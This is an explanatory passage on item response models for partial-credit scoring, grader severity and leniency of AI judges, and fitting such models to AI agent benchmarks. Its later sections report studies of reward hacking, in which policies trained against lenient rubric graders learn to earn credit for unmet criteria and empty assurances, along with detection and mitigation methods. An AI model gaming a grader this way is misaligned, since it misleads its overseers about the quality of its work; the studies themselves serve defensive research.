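### Are the parameters the difficulties of steps?

Masters introduced the partial credit model by describing a person who works through the parts of a problem in order and is scored on the number completed. Molenaar objected in 1983 to the interpretation this suggests, that b₂ is the difficulty of the second part. Verhelst and Verstralen give an example that shows why that interpretation is wrong.

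Their problem begins with (1/2 + 0.25) / 0.03. Pupils first add and then divide, which gives 25. In one version the third step is to take the square root. In another it is an integral that only a few mathematically gifted 15-year-olds could solve. The addition and the division are the same in both, so if b₂ is the difficulty of dividing, it should be the same too. Verhelst and Verstralen suppose that pupils of one particular ability, θ₀, would score as follows:

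| Third step | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 10% | 45% | 15% | 30% |
| Integral | 10% | 45% | 45% | almost none |

In the square-root version, 60 of every 100 pupils scored 1 or 2, and 15 of those 60, or one in four, scored 2. The partial credit model therefore puts b₂ at θ₀ + ln 3, about 1.1 above the pupils' ability. In the integral version, half of the pupils who scored 1 or 2 scored 2, so b₂ equals θ₀. The division seems to get easier when a harder question follows it.

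The sequential model doesn't have this problem. In both versions, 45 of the 90 pupils who could add could also divide, so b₂ equals θ₀ each time. The graded response model also gives the same b₂ for both versions, because 45 of every 100 pupils scored at least 2. However, its b₂ depends on the earlier steps. If the addition were easier, more pupils would reach the division and b₂ would fall, even though the division was just as hard.

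A little algebra shows where the partial credit parameter goes wrong. If people really do take the steps in order, then

P(score = 2) / P(score = 1) = p₂(1 − p₃) / (1 − p₂)

This expression includes the factor 1 − p₃ because scoring exactly 2 requires failing step 3. Without that factor, it would depend only on the second step. When step 3 is easy, most of those who pass step 2 go on to score 3, so a score of 2 is rare and looks hard to get. If the evaluator gave pipeline agents a ready-made script for rebuilding the tables, the partial credit parameter for repairing the records would rise, even though the repair itself would be the same.

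The factor also varies with ability, so no fixed set of difficulties makes the partial credit model equivalent to a sequential process. With the sequential difficulties of the worked example, the partial credit model would need b₂ = 0.70 to match the ratio of 2s to 1s for an agent of ability 0, but b₂ = 2.20 for an agent of ability 3.

Tutz (2018), in *On the Construction of Adjacent Categories Latent Trait Models from Binary Variables*, attributes the confusion to people ignoring a condition when they interpret the parameters. In the pipeline, b₃ describes how hard it is to score 3 instead of 2, given that the run scored 2 or 3. Anyone who knows that the run scored 2 or 3 already knows most of the result. Tutz looked for a natural process that would first narrow a performance down to two neighbouring scores and then choose between them, but didn't find a convincing one.

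Tutz also proves that comparing every score with 0, instead of with its neighbour, gives the same model with its parameters rearranged. In the worked example, the probability of a 3 divided by the probability of a 0 is 0.064 / 0.174, or about 0.37, which is exp(3θ − b₁ − b₂ − b₃) = exp(−1). Since the choice of comparisons doesn't change any probability, it is hard to believe that one particular set describes what agents do in order.

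Masters came to largely the same view. *The analysis of partial credit scoring* (1988) already contrasts the model's parameters with the difficulties of parts that a marker scores separately. Masters (1992), in *Rasch-Andrich Thresholds and Rasch-Thurstone Thresholds*, accepts that the parameters only make sense for two scores at a time and can come in any order. Andrich (1998), in *Thresholds, Steps and Rating Scale Conceptualization*, objects even to the word "step", asking how many steps a rock takes to get to its weight. In Andrich's view, a measurement model locates a person or a rock on a scale and doesn't describe how they got there. The parties now mostly agree that partial credit parameters aren't step difficulties, but they still disagree about what it means when the parameters come out in the wrong order.

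### A better reason to use the partial credit model

Verhelst and Verstralen also found that the model is useful for scoring checks that aren't locally independent, and checks within one agent task usually aren't. They prove that if the evaluator records only how many checks a run passed, not which ones, the count follows the partial credit model exactly for a large family of dependent checks, including some in which three or more checks interact. They also prove the converse, that any set of partial credit parameters could have come from a sum of such checks.

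The partial credit model represents dependence between checks through its parameters. Suppose a task has two checks, and agents of ability 0 pass each one half the time. If the checks are independent, a quarter of the runs score 0, half score 1 and a quarter score 2, so b₁ = ln(25/50) = −0.69 and b₂ = ln(50/25) = 0.69. Now suppose both checks test tables built by the same script and agree in five runs out of six. The scores 0, 1 and 2 then occur in 5/12, 2/12 and 5/12 of the runs. Agents still pass each check half the time, but b₁ is now ln(5/2) = 0.92 and b₂ is ln(2/5) = −0.92.

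Modeling the count also takes only ten parameters for ten checks, while describing every possible interaction among them would take 1,023. When the checks are independent, the standard errors for ability are no worse than under Rasch's model, because the total is a sufficient statistic in both models.

The result holds only if different tasks are locally independent of each other and the strength of the dependence within a task doesn't change with ability. Steps in a strict sequence violate the second condition, as the shift from 0.70 to 2.20 showed. Verhelst and Verstralen add that the model may still fail if, for example, tasks differ in discrimination or measure more than one ability.

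### When the thresholds come out of order

Psychometricians call the parameters of the partial credit model thresholds. The thresholds are disordered if a later one has a lower value than an earlier one, as in the example of the two dependent checks. The graded response model rules this out because it would produce negative probabilities. Swapping b₂ and b₃ in the worked example would give score 2 a probability of 0.1824 − 0.3775 = −0.1951. Disorder in the partial credit model has caused a long argument, although a hard step before an easy one is uncontroversial in the sequential model.

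*Disordered Steps?* (Shaw, Wright and Linacre, 1992), in the newsletter *Rasch Measurement Transactions*, responds to a reader who had analysed a mathematics exam with 47 questions, each marked from 0 to 9. The reader found that a partly correct answer sometimes seemed harder to achieve than a perfect one. To explain how this can happen, the reply uses an imaginary test in which children count to ten. A child who can't count to 1 scores 0, one who stops between 1 and 6 scores 1, one who stops at 7 scores 2, and one who reaches at least 8 scores 3.

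Each score plainly represents more success than the one below it, but few children will stop at exactly 7. Suppose that among children of ability 0, 10% score 0, 50% score 1, 5% score 2 and 35% score 3. The thresholds are

b₁ = ln(10/50) = −1.61, b₂ = ln(50/5) = 2.30, b₃ = ln(5/35) = −1.95

The third threshold is far below the second, although counting to 8 is no easier than counting to 7. The thresholds are out of order because of how the examiner drew the levels. Suppose the same children are scored differently, with a 1 for stopping between 1 and 3 and a 2 for stopping between 4 and 7, and that these groups contain 20% and 35% of the children. Their counting ability hasn't changed, but the thresholds are now −0.69, −0.56 and 0, which are in order.

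Andrich would say that the first version of the test was faulty. Thresholds are supposed to mark points in order along a scale, so if they come out in the wrong order, the process of locating the person on that scale has gone wrong. He compares this to finding that some pass/fail questions discriminate much more sharply than others. There may be a good explanation, but the data still show that the ordering "is not working as intended".

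*The Rasch Rating Model and the Disordered Threshold Controversy* (Adams, Wu and Wilson, 2012) argues that if the data fit the model, the scores are in order even when the thresholds are not, and that disordered thresholds only reflect how many people got each score. The model's formula supports this. The ratio of the chance of a higher score to the chance of a lower one always rises with ability, because thresholds make the ratio larger or smaller but can't make it fall as ability rises. *Disordered Rasch-Andrich thresholds*, a help page for the Rasch software Winsteps, gives an extreme example with 500 observations in the bottom category, 10 in the middle and 490 at the top. The thresholds are about 3.9 and −3.9, but the data can still fit the model perfectly.

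Rare middle scores also occur in real exams. In Muraki's mathematics data, 10% of students got the middle score on one three-level question and 1% got it on another. The middle score was not the most likely result at any ability on either question. On one question from the exam in *Disordered Steps?*, only two of the 60 results were a 5. The threshold for entering score 5 was 58.8 on that analysis's scale, and the threshold for leaving it was 47.4.

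For such cases, Masters advises interpreting Thurstone thresholds instead. These are the abilities at which half of all runs reach a given score or higher, so they have the same meaning as the boundaries in the graded response model and are always in order. For the partial credit version of the worked example, they are −1.18, 0.42 and 1.76, instead of −1, 0.5 and 1.5. For the exam question with two 5s, the Thurstone thresholds on either side of that score were 53.6 and 53.9, so a score of 5 covered a very narrow band of ability. As a rule of thumb, *Category, Step and Threshold* (Linacre, 2001) associates disorder with scores that cover less than about one unit on the ability scale.

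Adams and colleagues have the stronger statistical argument. Disordered thresholds don't show that a score of 2 represents less ability than a score of 1. Linacre suggests checking this more directly by comparing the average ability of those who got each score. If the averages are out of sequence and the model fits badly, the scoring key probably has the levels in the wrong order.

Andrich's position still makes sense as design advice, because someone should find out why a level is so rare. Its description may be so vague that graders avoid it. In the pipeline, a level for getting only some of the twelve tables right would be rare if one script builds them all. In that case, rewording the rubric wouldn't help, and merging the middle scores would lose little. But a rare score can also be useful. If only 1% of runs repair every record and then fail to rebuild the tables, an engineer may want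 to look at those runs. Merging levels automatically to get the thresholds in order would hide them.

### A rule for choosing

The sequential model suits tasks in which later steps require earlier ones and the score is the number of steps passed before the first failure. The first three steps of the pipeline fit if the grader gives no credit for tables built from bad records. Each parameter then describes one step among the agents that reached it, so developers can see where agents get stuck. Linacre explains in *Beyond Partial Credit* that adding a harder level at the top of a sequential scale leaves the lower levels unchanged, while adding one to a partial credit scale changes the calibration of every threshold. An evaluator could therefore put the ledger check back as a fourth step and keep the first three difficulties.

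Follow-through credit breaks the sequence, because a run can fail to repair the records and still get the point for the tables. An alternative route that skips a step also breaks it. Linacre later added a note to *Beyond Partial Credit* saying that, in practice, too many outside factors interfere for a purely sequential model to work well, and that an ordinary rating scale is usually better. The note is based on one analyst's experience and gives no data, but long agent tasks have plenty of outside factors, such as a tool that fails for a while. It would be sensible to fit another model as well and see which one predicts the scores better.

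The graded response model suits a score that summarises quality, such as a grader's rating of a written diagnosis from 0 for useless to 3 for complete. Such a rating has no sequence of steps to model, because an agent doesn't produce a useless diagnosis and then a mediocre one on the way to a complete one. The model's boundaries are easy to use because they show, for example, how able an agent must be before half of its diagnoses are at least acceptable. The partial credit model can also describe such ratings, and is better if the evaluator wants to rank agents by their total scores. *What is an Ordinal Latent Trait Model?* (2019) proves that the usual versions of all three models treat the scores as ordered, so mathematics alone doesn't settle the choice. Penfield recommends considering the response process, the fit to the data and the number of test takers. Penfield would leave discrimination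 out of the model with fewer than about 400 test takers, and agent benchmarks often have only a few dozen.

Verhelst and Verstralen's result makes the partial credit model the natural choice for a count of checks in no particular order. In a sales-analysis task from *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, a run met nine checklist items but failed the tenth, the final verification of the result, and scored 0.9. A sequential model would be wrong here if a run can miss an early item and still meet later ones. But the partial credit model uses only the count, so it does not distinguish this run from one that passed the final verification and missed a minor item. If the difference matters, the evaluator has to score the final verification separately.

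## Grading the steps, and what training does to a lenient grader

A score depends on both the run and the grader. Suppose graders rate the pipeline agent's written diagnosis from 0 to 3, and the agent names the right component but doesn't explain the error. One grader gives this a 2 and another a 1. Researchers in educational measurement have long handled such differences by including the graders in the data and estimating their habits with a statistical model.

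Severity is a tendency to give lower marks than other graders would give the same work. It matters most when different graders mark different agents, or when there is a pass mark. Halo is a tendency to let an overall impression influence the marks for separate criteria, as when a well-written report also earns credit for a repair the agent never made. With enough halo, a rubric of ten criteria gives an evaluator little more information than one overall mark. Central tendency is a tendency to overuse the middle of the scale, which makes agents look more alike than they are.

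### A severity term for each grader

Linacre's many-facet Rasch model, from 1989, gives each grader a severity. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it as

log( P(score = k) / P(score = k − 1) ) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here θ is the quality of the work, δ is the difficulty of the item, α is the severity of the grader and τ_k is the threshold for score k. This is the partial credit formula with b_k split into δ, α and τ_k. If the grader is one unit stricter or the item is one unit harder, the odds of the higher of two neighbouring scores fall by a factor of e, about 2.7. The item may also be an aspect of quality. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the model separately to human and AI graders of summaries, with a term for how hard it is to get high marks on each aspect.

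Suppose the diagnosis item has δ = 0 and thresholds of −1, 0 and 1. The average score then depends only on θ − α:

| θ − α | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 2.22 |

A strict grader with a severity (α) of 1 gives agent A's diagnoses an average of 1.50, and a lenient grader with a severity of −1 gives agent B's an average of 2.22. A is better despite its lower average. An average of 1.50 means that θ − α = 0, so A's θ is 1. An average of 2.22 means that θ − α = 1, so B's θ is 0. A grader with a severity of 0 would have given A an average of 2.22 and B an average of 1.50.

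The evaluator can only make this correction if the graders' work overlaps. If the strict grader marks only A and the lenient one only B, raising θ and α together leaves every probability unchanged, so the evaluator can't distinguish a good agent with a strict grader from a mediocre agent with an average one. Having both graders mark some of the same runs solves the problem. This is expensive with human examiners but easy with AI graders, which can all mark every run.

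The model also assumes that a grader's severity stays the same. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses of common versions, since real graders may be harsher on some subjects than others, and their severity may change as they grade.

### How strict AI graders are

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 AI models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks, and the strictest averaged 189 points below. Yet all 12 had correlations with the human marks between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant shift in marks does not affect correlation. A grader's correlation with human marks therefore cannot be used to judge how strict it is.

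The human marks came from essay-correction websites that don't document their graders, so it's hard to say which models were too strict. The spread between models doesn't depend on those marks, though. Sunkavalli also used English essays that two trained people had each marked. On average the two people differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the AI graders spread over 15–33% of it. Comparing 11 models with two people exaggerates the contrast, but the standard deviation of AI severity was still 8 to 15 times the one implied by the two people's marks.

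Averaging repeated marks from one model made its scores more stable but not much more accurate. Changing the model's version could shift scores a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same essays 133 points less than Sonnet 4.5, so upgrading a benchmark's grader between two rounds could make unchanged agents appear to decline. A small set of human-marked work helps, since re-marking 20 such essays was enough to detect four of the study's five version changes. Subtracting each model's average error on 100 of them cut the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160. The remaining error came from disagreements about particular essays, which can't be removed by adjusting all of a model's scores by the same amount. On two of the four English essay sets, every AI grader was harsher on good essays than on weak ones, while on another set graders were usually harsher on weak essays.

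Grading each criterion in a separate call is a simple way to reduce halo. Sunkavalli found that it roughly halved the leftover correlation between criteria, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16. There was no convincing evidence that the AI graders had more halo than trained people when both marked the same essays.

AI graders can be lenient or severe. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), the language model was more lenient than both the human graders and an older machine learning system. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026), six model configurations marked a university exam. With the basic prompt, they sometimes took off too many points and missed valid partial reasoning. A prompt that asked for liberal partial credit reduced the average error per question for every model family. An evaluator therefore has to measure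 severity for the particular model, prompt and kind of work.

### Item response studies of AI graders

Small changes to a prompt can also affect an AI grader. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, using Samejima's graded response model. They treated the texts or images being judged as students and four wordings of one grader's prompt as exam questions. The wordings were the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. Each wording had its own discrimination and thresholds, but each text or image had the same quality under all four.

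Choi and colleagues summarise the results with two numbers. For the first, they grouped the texts by the score they got under a given wording and calculated how much the estimated quality varied within each group. They then measured how much this spread changed between wordings by dividing its standard deviation by its mean, and accepted values up to 0.10. The second number is reliability, the share of variation in estimated quality that isn't estimation error, and they required it to be at least 0.70.

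None of the seven graders met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o met both for the relevance, consistency and fluency of summaries, but its value for coherence on the first measure was 0.29. More detailed instructions generally made graders less sensitive to wording, and asking for step-by-step reasoning often helped further. The number of score levels mattered more for reliability. When graders rated the naturalness of dialogue on five points instead of three, reliability rose from 0.57–0.87 to 0.91–0.95. Using seven points did not consistently raise it further.

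These measures can miss two serious faults. If a typing error made a grader slightly stricter about everything, the texts within each score could be as similar as before, so the first measure would barely change, though the fitted thresholds would show the shift. Reliability measures only how consistent a grader is with itself. On image tasks it ranged from 0.80 to 0.96, even though the graders' scores had almost no correlation with human ratings.

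*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) instead treated the graders as test-takers. Seventeen open models with up to 14 billion parameters sorted school science answers into five classes, including correct, partially correct and contradictory. A Rasch model then estimated how good each grader was and how hard each answer was to grade, adjusting for graders who did unusually well or badly on a particular question.

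On the hardest fifth of answers in one dataset, Gemma-3-12B was right 16.6% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 2.1%. These figures are low partly because an answer counts as hard when these same graders get it wrong. The direction of the mistakes is more informative. As difficulty rose, the graders increasingly chose "partially correct" for answers from every other class, a bias called central tendency. They also often marked difficult partially correct answers as fully correct. These models are small by current standards, but such graders are attractive for training because they are cheap to run and training may need millions of verdicts.

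### Partial marks for mathematical proofs

AI graders usually give incomplete proofs too much credit, at least when they have no reference solution. People also find partial credit hard to assign. In *IMProofBench* (2025), human graders used a scale from 0 to 3 to score the progress AI answers made on research-level problems. Two graders gave the same score in 56.2% of comparisons and were within one point of each other in 89.6%.

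In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark AI solutions to olympiad problems on a scale from 0 to 7. It did fairly well on solutions worth 5 or more but tended to overmark those worth less, often by giving credit for incomplete outlines. On one set of solutions, its marks had a correlation of 0.67 with the human marks but were off by 2.3 points on average. Giving every solution the mean human mark would have produced a smaller average error of 1.9 points.

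An unfinished proof can be harder to mark than a complete one. A grader can check a complete proof line by line, but to mark an unfinished one it has to determine whether the approach could work and how much is left. Being able to solve the problem another way doesn't answer those questions. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore gave the grader a collection of known solutions. The grader found the group of solutions closest to the attempt, broke their approach into its main steps, divided the seven points among those steps, and then marked the attempt. Agreement with human marks improved substantially.

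*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) measures how much a reference solution and marking scheme help a grader. Without them, a grader based on OpenAI's o3 overscored proofs worth 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. On proofs worth 5 to 7, though, it gave 0.8 points less than the grader that had them. Of the 20 largest disagreements between the two graders, 80% involved polished proofs with fundamental errors. Marking schemes written by human experts worked best. Even with these, the grader was sometimes too harsh, treating everything after a trivial slip as unproven where a human examiner would have given credit for later steps that followed correctly from it.

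AI graders can be lenient even with a rubric. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven AI graders with 48 experts on university-level proofs, using rubrics the experts had refined. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. On a scale from 0 to 1, Maverick's largest average overestimate was 0.36, compared with 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5.

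A grader can also fail to use the middle marks when it should. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes one that often did this with "almost correct" proofs, marking 98 of them correct and 27 incorrect. An automated search found a grader that marked only 70 of them correct and was about four percentage points more accurate overall, though it recognised slightly fewer of the fully correct proofs.

Some of these errors cancel out in a benchmark average. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that the best model had a mean absolute error of 18.4% when grading single proofs without reference material. Over 30 problems, a grader with reference solutions and guidelines could still rank models well. Training also averages over many runs, but averaging doesn't cancel a consistent tendency to score weak proofs too high.

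### What happens when a policy trains against the grader

A grader's average severity poorly predicts how well it will work in training. GRPO cancels out leniency that applies equally to every answer, but if the grader is more lenient towards one kind of answer, as with the credit for empty table files, training makes that kind more common.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this by using different graders for training and checking. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the training grader marked as met. The training grader was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap, weak model, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied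 the same rubrics to the same answers, but its verdicts did not affect the reward.

Every 25 training iterations, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that had just started to earn credit from the training grader. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

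If a policy newly earns credit on criteria worth 10 points and the panel unanimously rejects 4 points' worth of them, the rate is 40%. The table compares this rate with how often each training grader agreed with the panel's majority before training.

| Training grader | Subject | Agreement before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | medical | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
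| GPT-4o-mini | science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

When the policy was about two or four times as large, the medical rate under the weak grader again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

A high exploitation rate doesn't by itself prove reward hacking. If the answers stop improving and the grader mistakenly credits a different few criteria each time, all the new credit is wrong even though the policy has learned nothing about the grader. But random mistakes can't fully explain the reward curves, because under GPT-4o-mini the training reward kept climbing after the panel's reward had levelled off.

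Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, were similar. The policy's score under the weak grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under the strong grader, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level.

Ordinary accuracy tests would have given little warning. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the graders with human experts, using a measure that weights passes and failures equally. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 on medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, yet during training GPT-4o-mini awarded about seven times as many wrong credits.

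### Three kinds of wrong credit

Mahmoud and colleagues had an AI model explain and classify 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. The three kinds are easy to picture in the pipeline task:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the grader accepted only some of them. For example, the rubric asks for the faulty component and the night it first failed, and the agent names only the component.
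- In 34.6%, the grader credited something the answer never stated. The agent says that the totals are wrong, and the grader takes this as a warning that last month's report is wrong too.
- In 29.4%, the grader accepted something related to the requirement but different from it, such as blame for the database when the fault was in the script that loads it.

The proportions of each kind of mistake hardly changed during training and were similar for both graders, so better graders made the same kinds of mistake less often. The largest group, 32.9% of cases, involved criteria that required two things when the answer had only one. It would make sense to split such criteria before training and keep their total weight the same.

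### Finding the point to stop

Running three expensive models on every criterion is often impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that needs no outside grader. The self-internalization gap compares how likely the policy finds an answer with and without the rubric in view. The policy first writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in its prompt. For each answer, the researchers then calculate

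gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

and average the result over all answers. If the two log-probabilities are −1.4 and −0.9, the gap is −0.5. A gap close to zero means that the policy already tends to write what it would write if it could see the rubric.

Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak grader, the gap stopped improving partway through training, about when the panel's reward peaked, but nothing in the training reward indicated that training should stop. In the medical runs with three sizes of policy, stopping where the gap was smallest lowered panel reward by at most 0.13%, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the highest training reward. Using the gap to decide when to stop therefore had a modest benefit in these runs, though the benefit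 might be larger in a longer run.

The gap works because the answers written with the rubric in view were good throughout. The untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the criteria, higher than any trained version scored without seeing them.

### A strong grader with an incomplete rubric

Even if a grader judges every criterion accurately, the answer may not be good. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the policy's answers from before and after it was trained with the strong medical grader. The panel's models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they didn't.

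On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on criteria for what an answer should contain and only 8.6% on criteria for correctness or what it should avoid. Training raised the share of the first kind of criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The medical answers also became 2.8 times as long. A policy can earn many points by mentioning everything relevant, and the rubric rarely penalises the extra errors.

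The comparison without a rubric has its own bias, because the judges were prompted to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This favours the untrained policy's short answers. Penalising errors this way is sensible in medicine, but the check against human experts covered only individual criteria, so doctors' overall preferences might differ. There was also only one training run in each setting. Still, the loss of factual correctness is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste, and it suggests that a better grader can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. The pipeline's rubric should therefore penalise changes to undamaged records as well as reward repairs to damaged ones.

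### Points for empty assurances

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) defines "vacuous credit" as points given for a requirement that the answer doesn't address at all. In its example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether the schedule depends on the region. Under the rubric, the model should ask where the patient lives. The model only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the criterion as met.

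Fan and Yoon tested how much such credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had been marked correct during training, had GPT-5.5 delete whatever satisfied a particular criterion, and graded them again. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When only generic statements were deleted, the two graders gave the credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Deleting the required content instead of generic statements therefore lowered the rate by only 11 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 25 for GPT-5.4-mini.

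One such mistake can reverse a training update. Suppose three runs each earn 0.5 and a fourth earns 0.6, of which 0.2 is vacuous. The mean is 0.525, so GRPO reinforces the fourth run and discourages the other three. Without the vacuous credit, the fourth run earns 0.4 and the mean is 0.475, so every advantage changes sign.

MetaRubric, the training method that Fan and Yoon propose, has the grader give each criterion three scores from 0 to 1: whether the answer satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether the evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three, so an empty assurance that gets 0.9 for satisfaction and 0.1 for content earns 0.1. The method also rewrites vague criteria during training, for instance from "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location", and gives more weight to kinds of criteria the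 policy often fails.

On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers, MetaRubric's accuracy was 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points higher than ordinary GRPO's for three models. Its lead over the best other GRPO variant for each model was only 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 points, and each setting had only one training run. Removing the check for content and evidence lowered scores by 1.22 points on a difficult subset of HealthBench and by 2.59 on a dental imaging benchmark.

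### Program checks before model judgements

Another remedy is to leave the AI grader fewer decisions. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLR³, a method for image-and-text tasks that uses programs to check every criterion with a definite answer. An AI model first extracts a value from the response, such as a time or a number, and a program compares it with the correct value. The extracting model never sees the correct value, so it can't copy it. Only criteria that need interpretation, such as whether two explanations mean the same thing, go to an AI judge.

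The extracted value has to be something the answer contains. If a program only checks that a model replied "yes" when asked whether the diagnosis is right, the model is still making the decision. In the pipeline task, a model could extract the name of the component the agent blames, and a program could compare it with the real fault. The table step doesn't need extraction, because a program can query the database.

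Yu and colleagues tested their grader on 1,000 deliberately bad answers, with and without the program check. The figures are the percentages of criteria that wrongly received credit:

| Bad answers | With program check | Without |
|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Written to fool the grader | 18.0% | 21.2% |

On ordinary answers, accuracy was 95.0% with the check and 95.3% without it, so testing only ordinary answers would have given no reason to add the check. When the AI graders could also see the correct values, wrong credit on the answers written to fool them rose from 18.0% to 22.4%.

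Policies trained with RLR³ averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 on 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data. Policies trained only on a program's check of the final answer averaged 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4. RLR³ also prevents minor criteria from making up for failures on essential ones, and it spreads out scores that are close together, so the program checks may account for only part of these gains.

The remaining 18% shows where the method is still weak. Among answers written to fool the grader, wrong credit was more common on criteria with program checks (21.4%) than on those left to the AI judge (13.7%). A program can compare two values correctly and still give the wrong verdict if a model extracted a value that the answer never gave. When the work leaves files or database records, having the program read them directly is safer.

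## Fitting the model to agents' results and checking it

Fitting any of these models requires a table of scores, with a row for each system and a column for each scored item. For agents, a row usually represents a language model together with its scaffold, the software that runs the model's commands and manages what it sees. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, note that a scaffold's search strategy and error recovery contribute a lot to the results, so an ability estimated from such a table partly reflects the scaffold.

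The choice of column is less obvious. Stanford University's *Conclusion*, a chapter from a later version of the same textbook, lists the meaning of "item" in an agent evaluation among the field's open questions. The pipeline could be one item with several levels or several pass/fail items. An evaluator can keep both options open by storing the verdict on every step of every run and marking the steps the agent never reached.

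These tables have few systems and many tasks, whereas in human testing thousands of people may answer a few dozen questions. Truong and Koyejo report tables of 134 systems by 500 tasks for SWE-bench, a software repair benchmark, and 14 by 812 for WebArena, which tests web browsing. Tables of individual checks are even more lopsided. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) combines results from 30 agent benchmarks. One of them, HarveyAI-Lab, has 1,000 legal tasks with 60,187 checks in total, and results from five agents.

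### Estimating abilities and difficulties together

Abilities and item parameters, such as difficulty, are both unknown at the start, so a simple method begins with rough guesses. It holds the item parameters fixed and finds the best-fitting ability for each agent, then holds the abilities fixed and finds the best-fitting item parameters, and repeats until the estimates barely change. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) uses a more general form of this method. Because the ability scale has no natural zero, the evaluator has to choose one, for example by setting the average ability to 0. Once the item parameters are stable, scoring a new agent is quick because only its ability is unknown.

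Extreme results can make the parameter estimates infinite. If every system passes a step, the best-fitting difficulty is minus infinity. If all the stronger systems pass a step and all the weaker ones fail, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. Such results often occur by chance in a small table. For example, five agents that each have an 80% chance of passing a step will all pass it about a third of the time.

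The usual solution is a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible, which pulls extreme estimates toward them. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested this on safety benchmarks with 192 language models and 5,067 items. They split the models into two halves of at most 96 each, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and measured their discrimination again in the other. Without priors, the items kept 28% of their discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. With priors, they kept 68% and 76%. Even with sensible priors, about a quarter to a third of the best items' apparent discrimination was noise at that sample size, and most agent benchmarks have results for even fewer systems.

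Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied the problem with simulated data, where the right answers are known. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six language model benchmarks, generated results under three common IRT models, and compared four estimation methods across 18,000 conditions:

- Marginal maximum likelihood fits the items while averaging over an assumed distribution of abilities.
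- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of parameters.
- Variational inference approximates the range of plausible parameters, usually faster.
- The fourth method trains a neural network to estimate the parameters.

The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, while the scalable ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates with few systems or when abilities were not normally distributed. Abilities in AI benchmarks are often skewed or clustered, for instance when a group of frontier models is much more capable than a group of small ones.

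Better algorithms can handle large tables. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) report that mirt, a standard IRT package, failed to converge on four of six benchmarks with 2,211 models each. Their method handled all six and ran 41 to 86 times faster than the next fastest. But it can't make up for having too few systems.

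### Related systems and repeated runs

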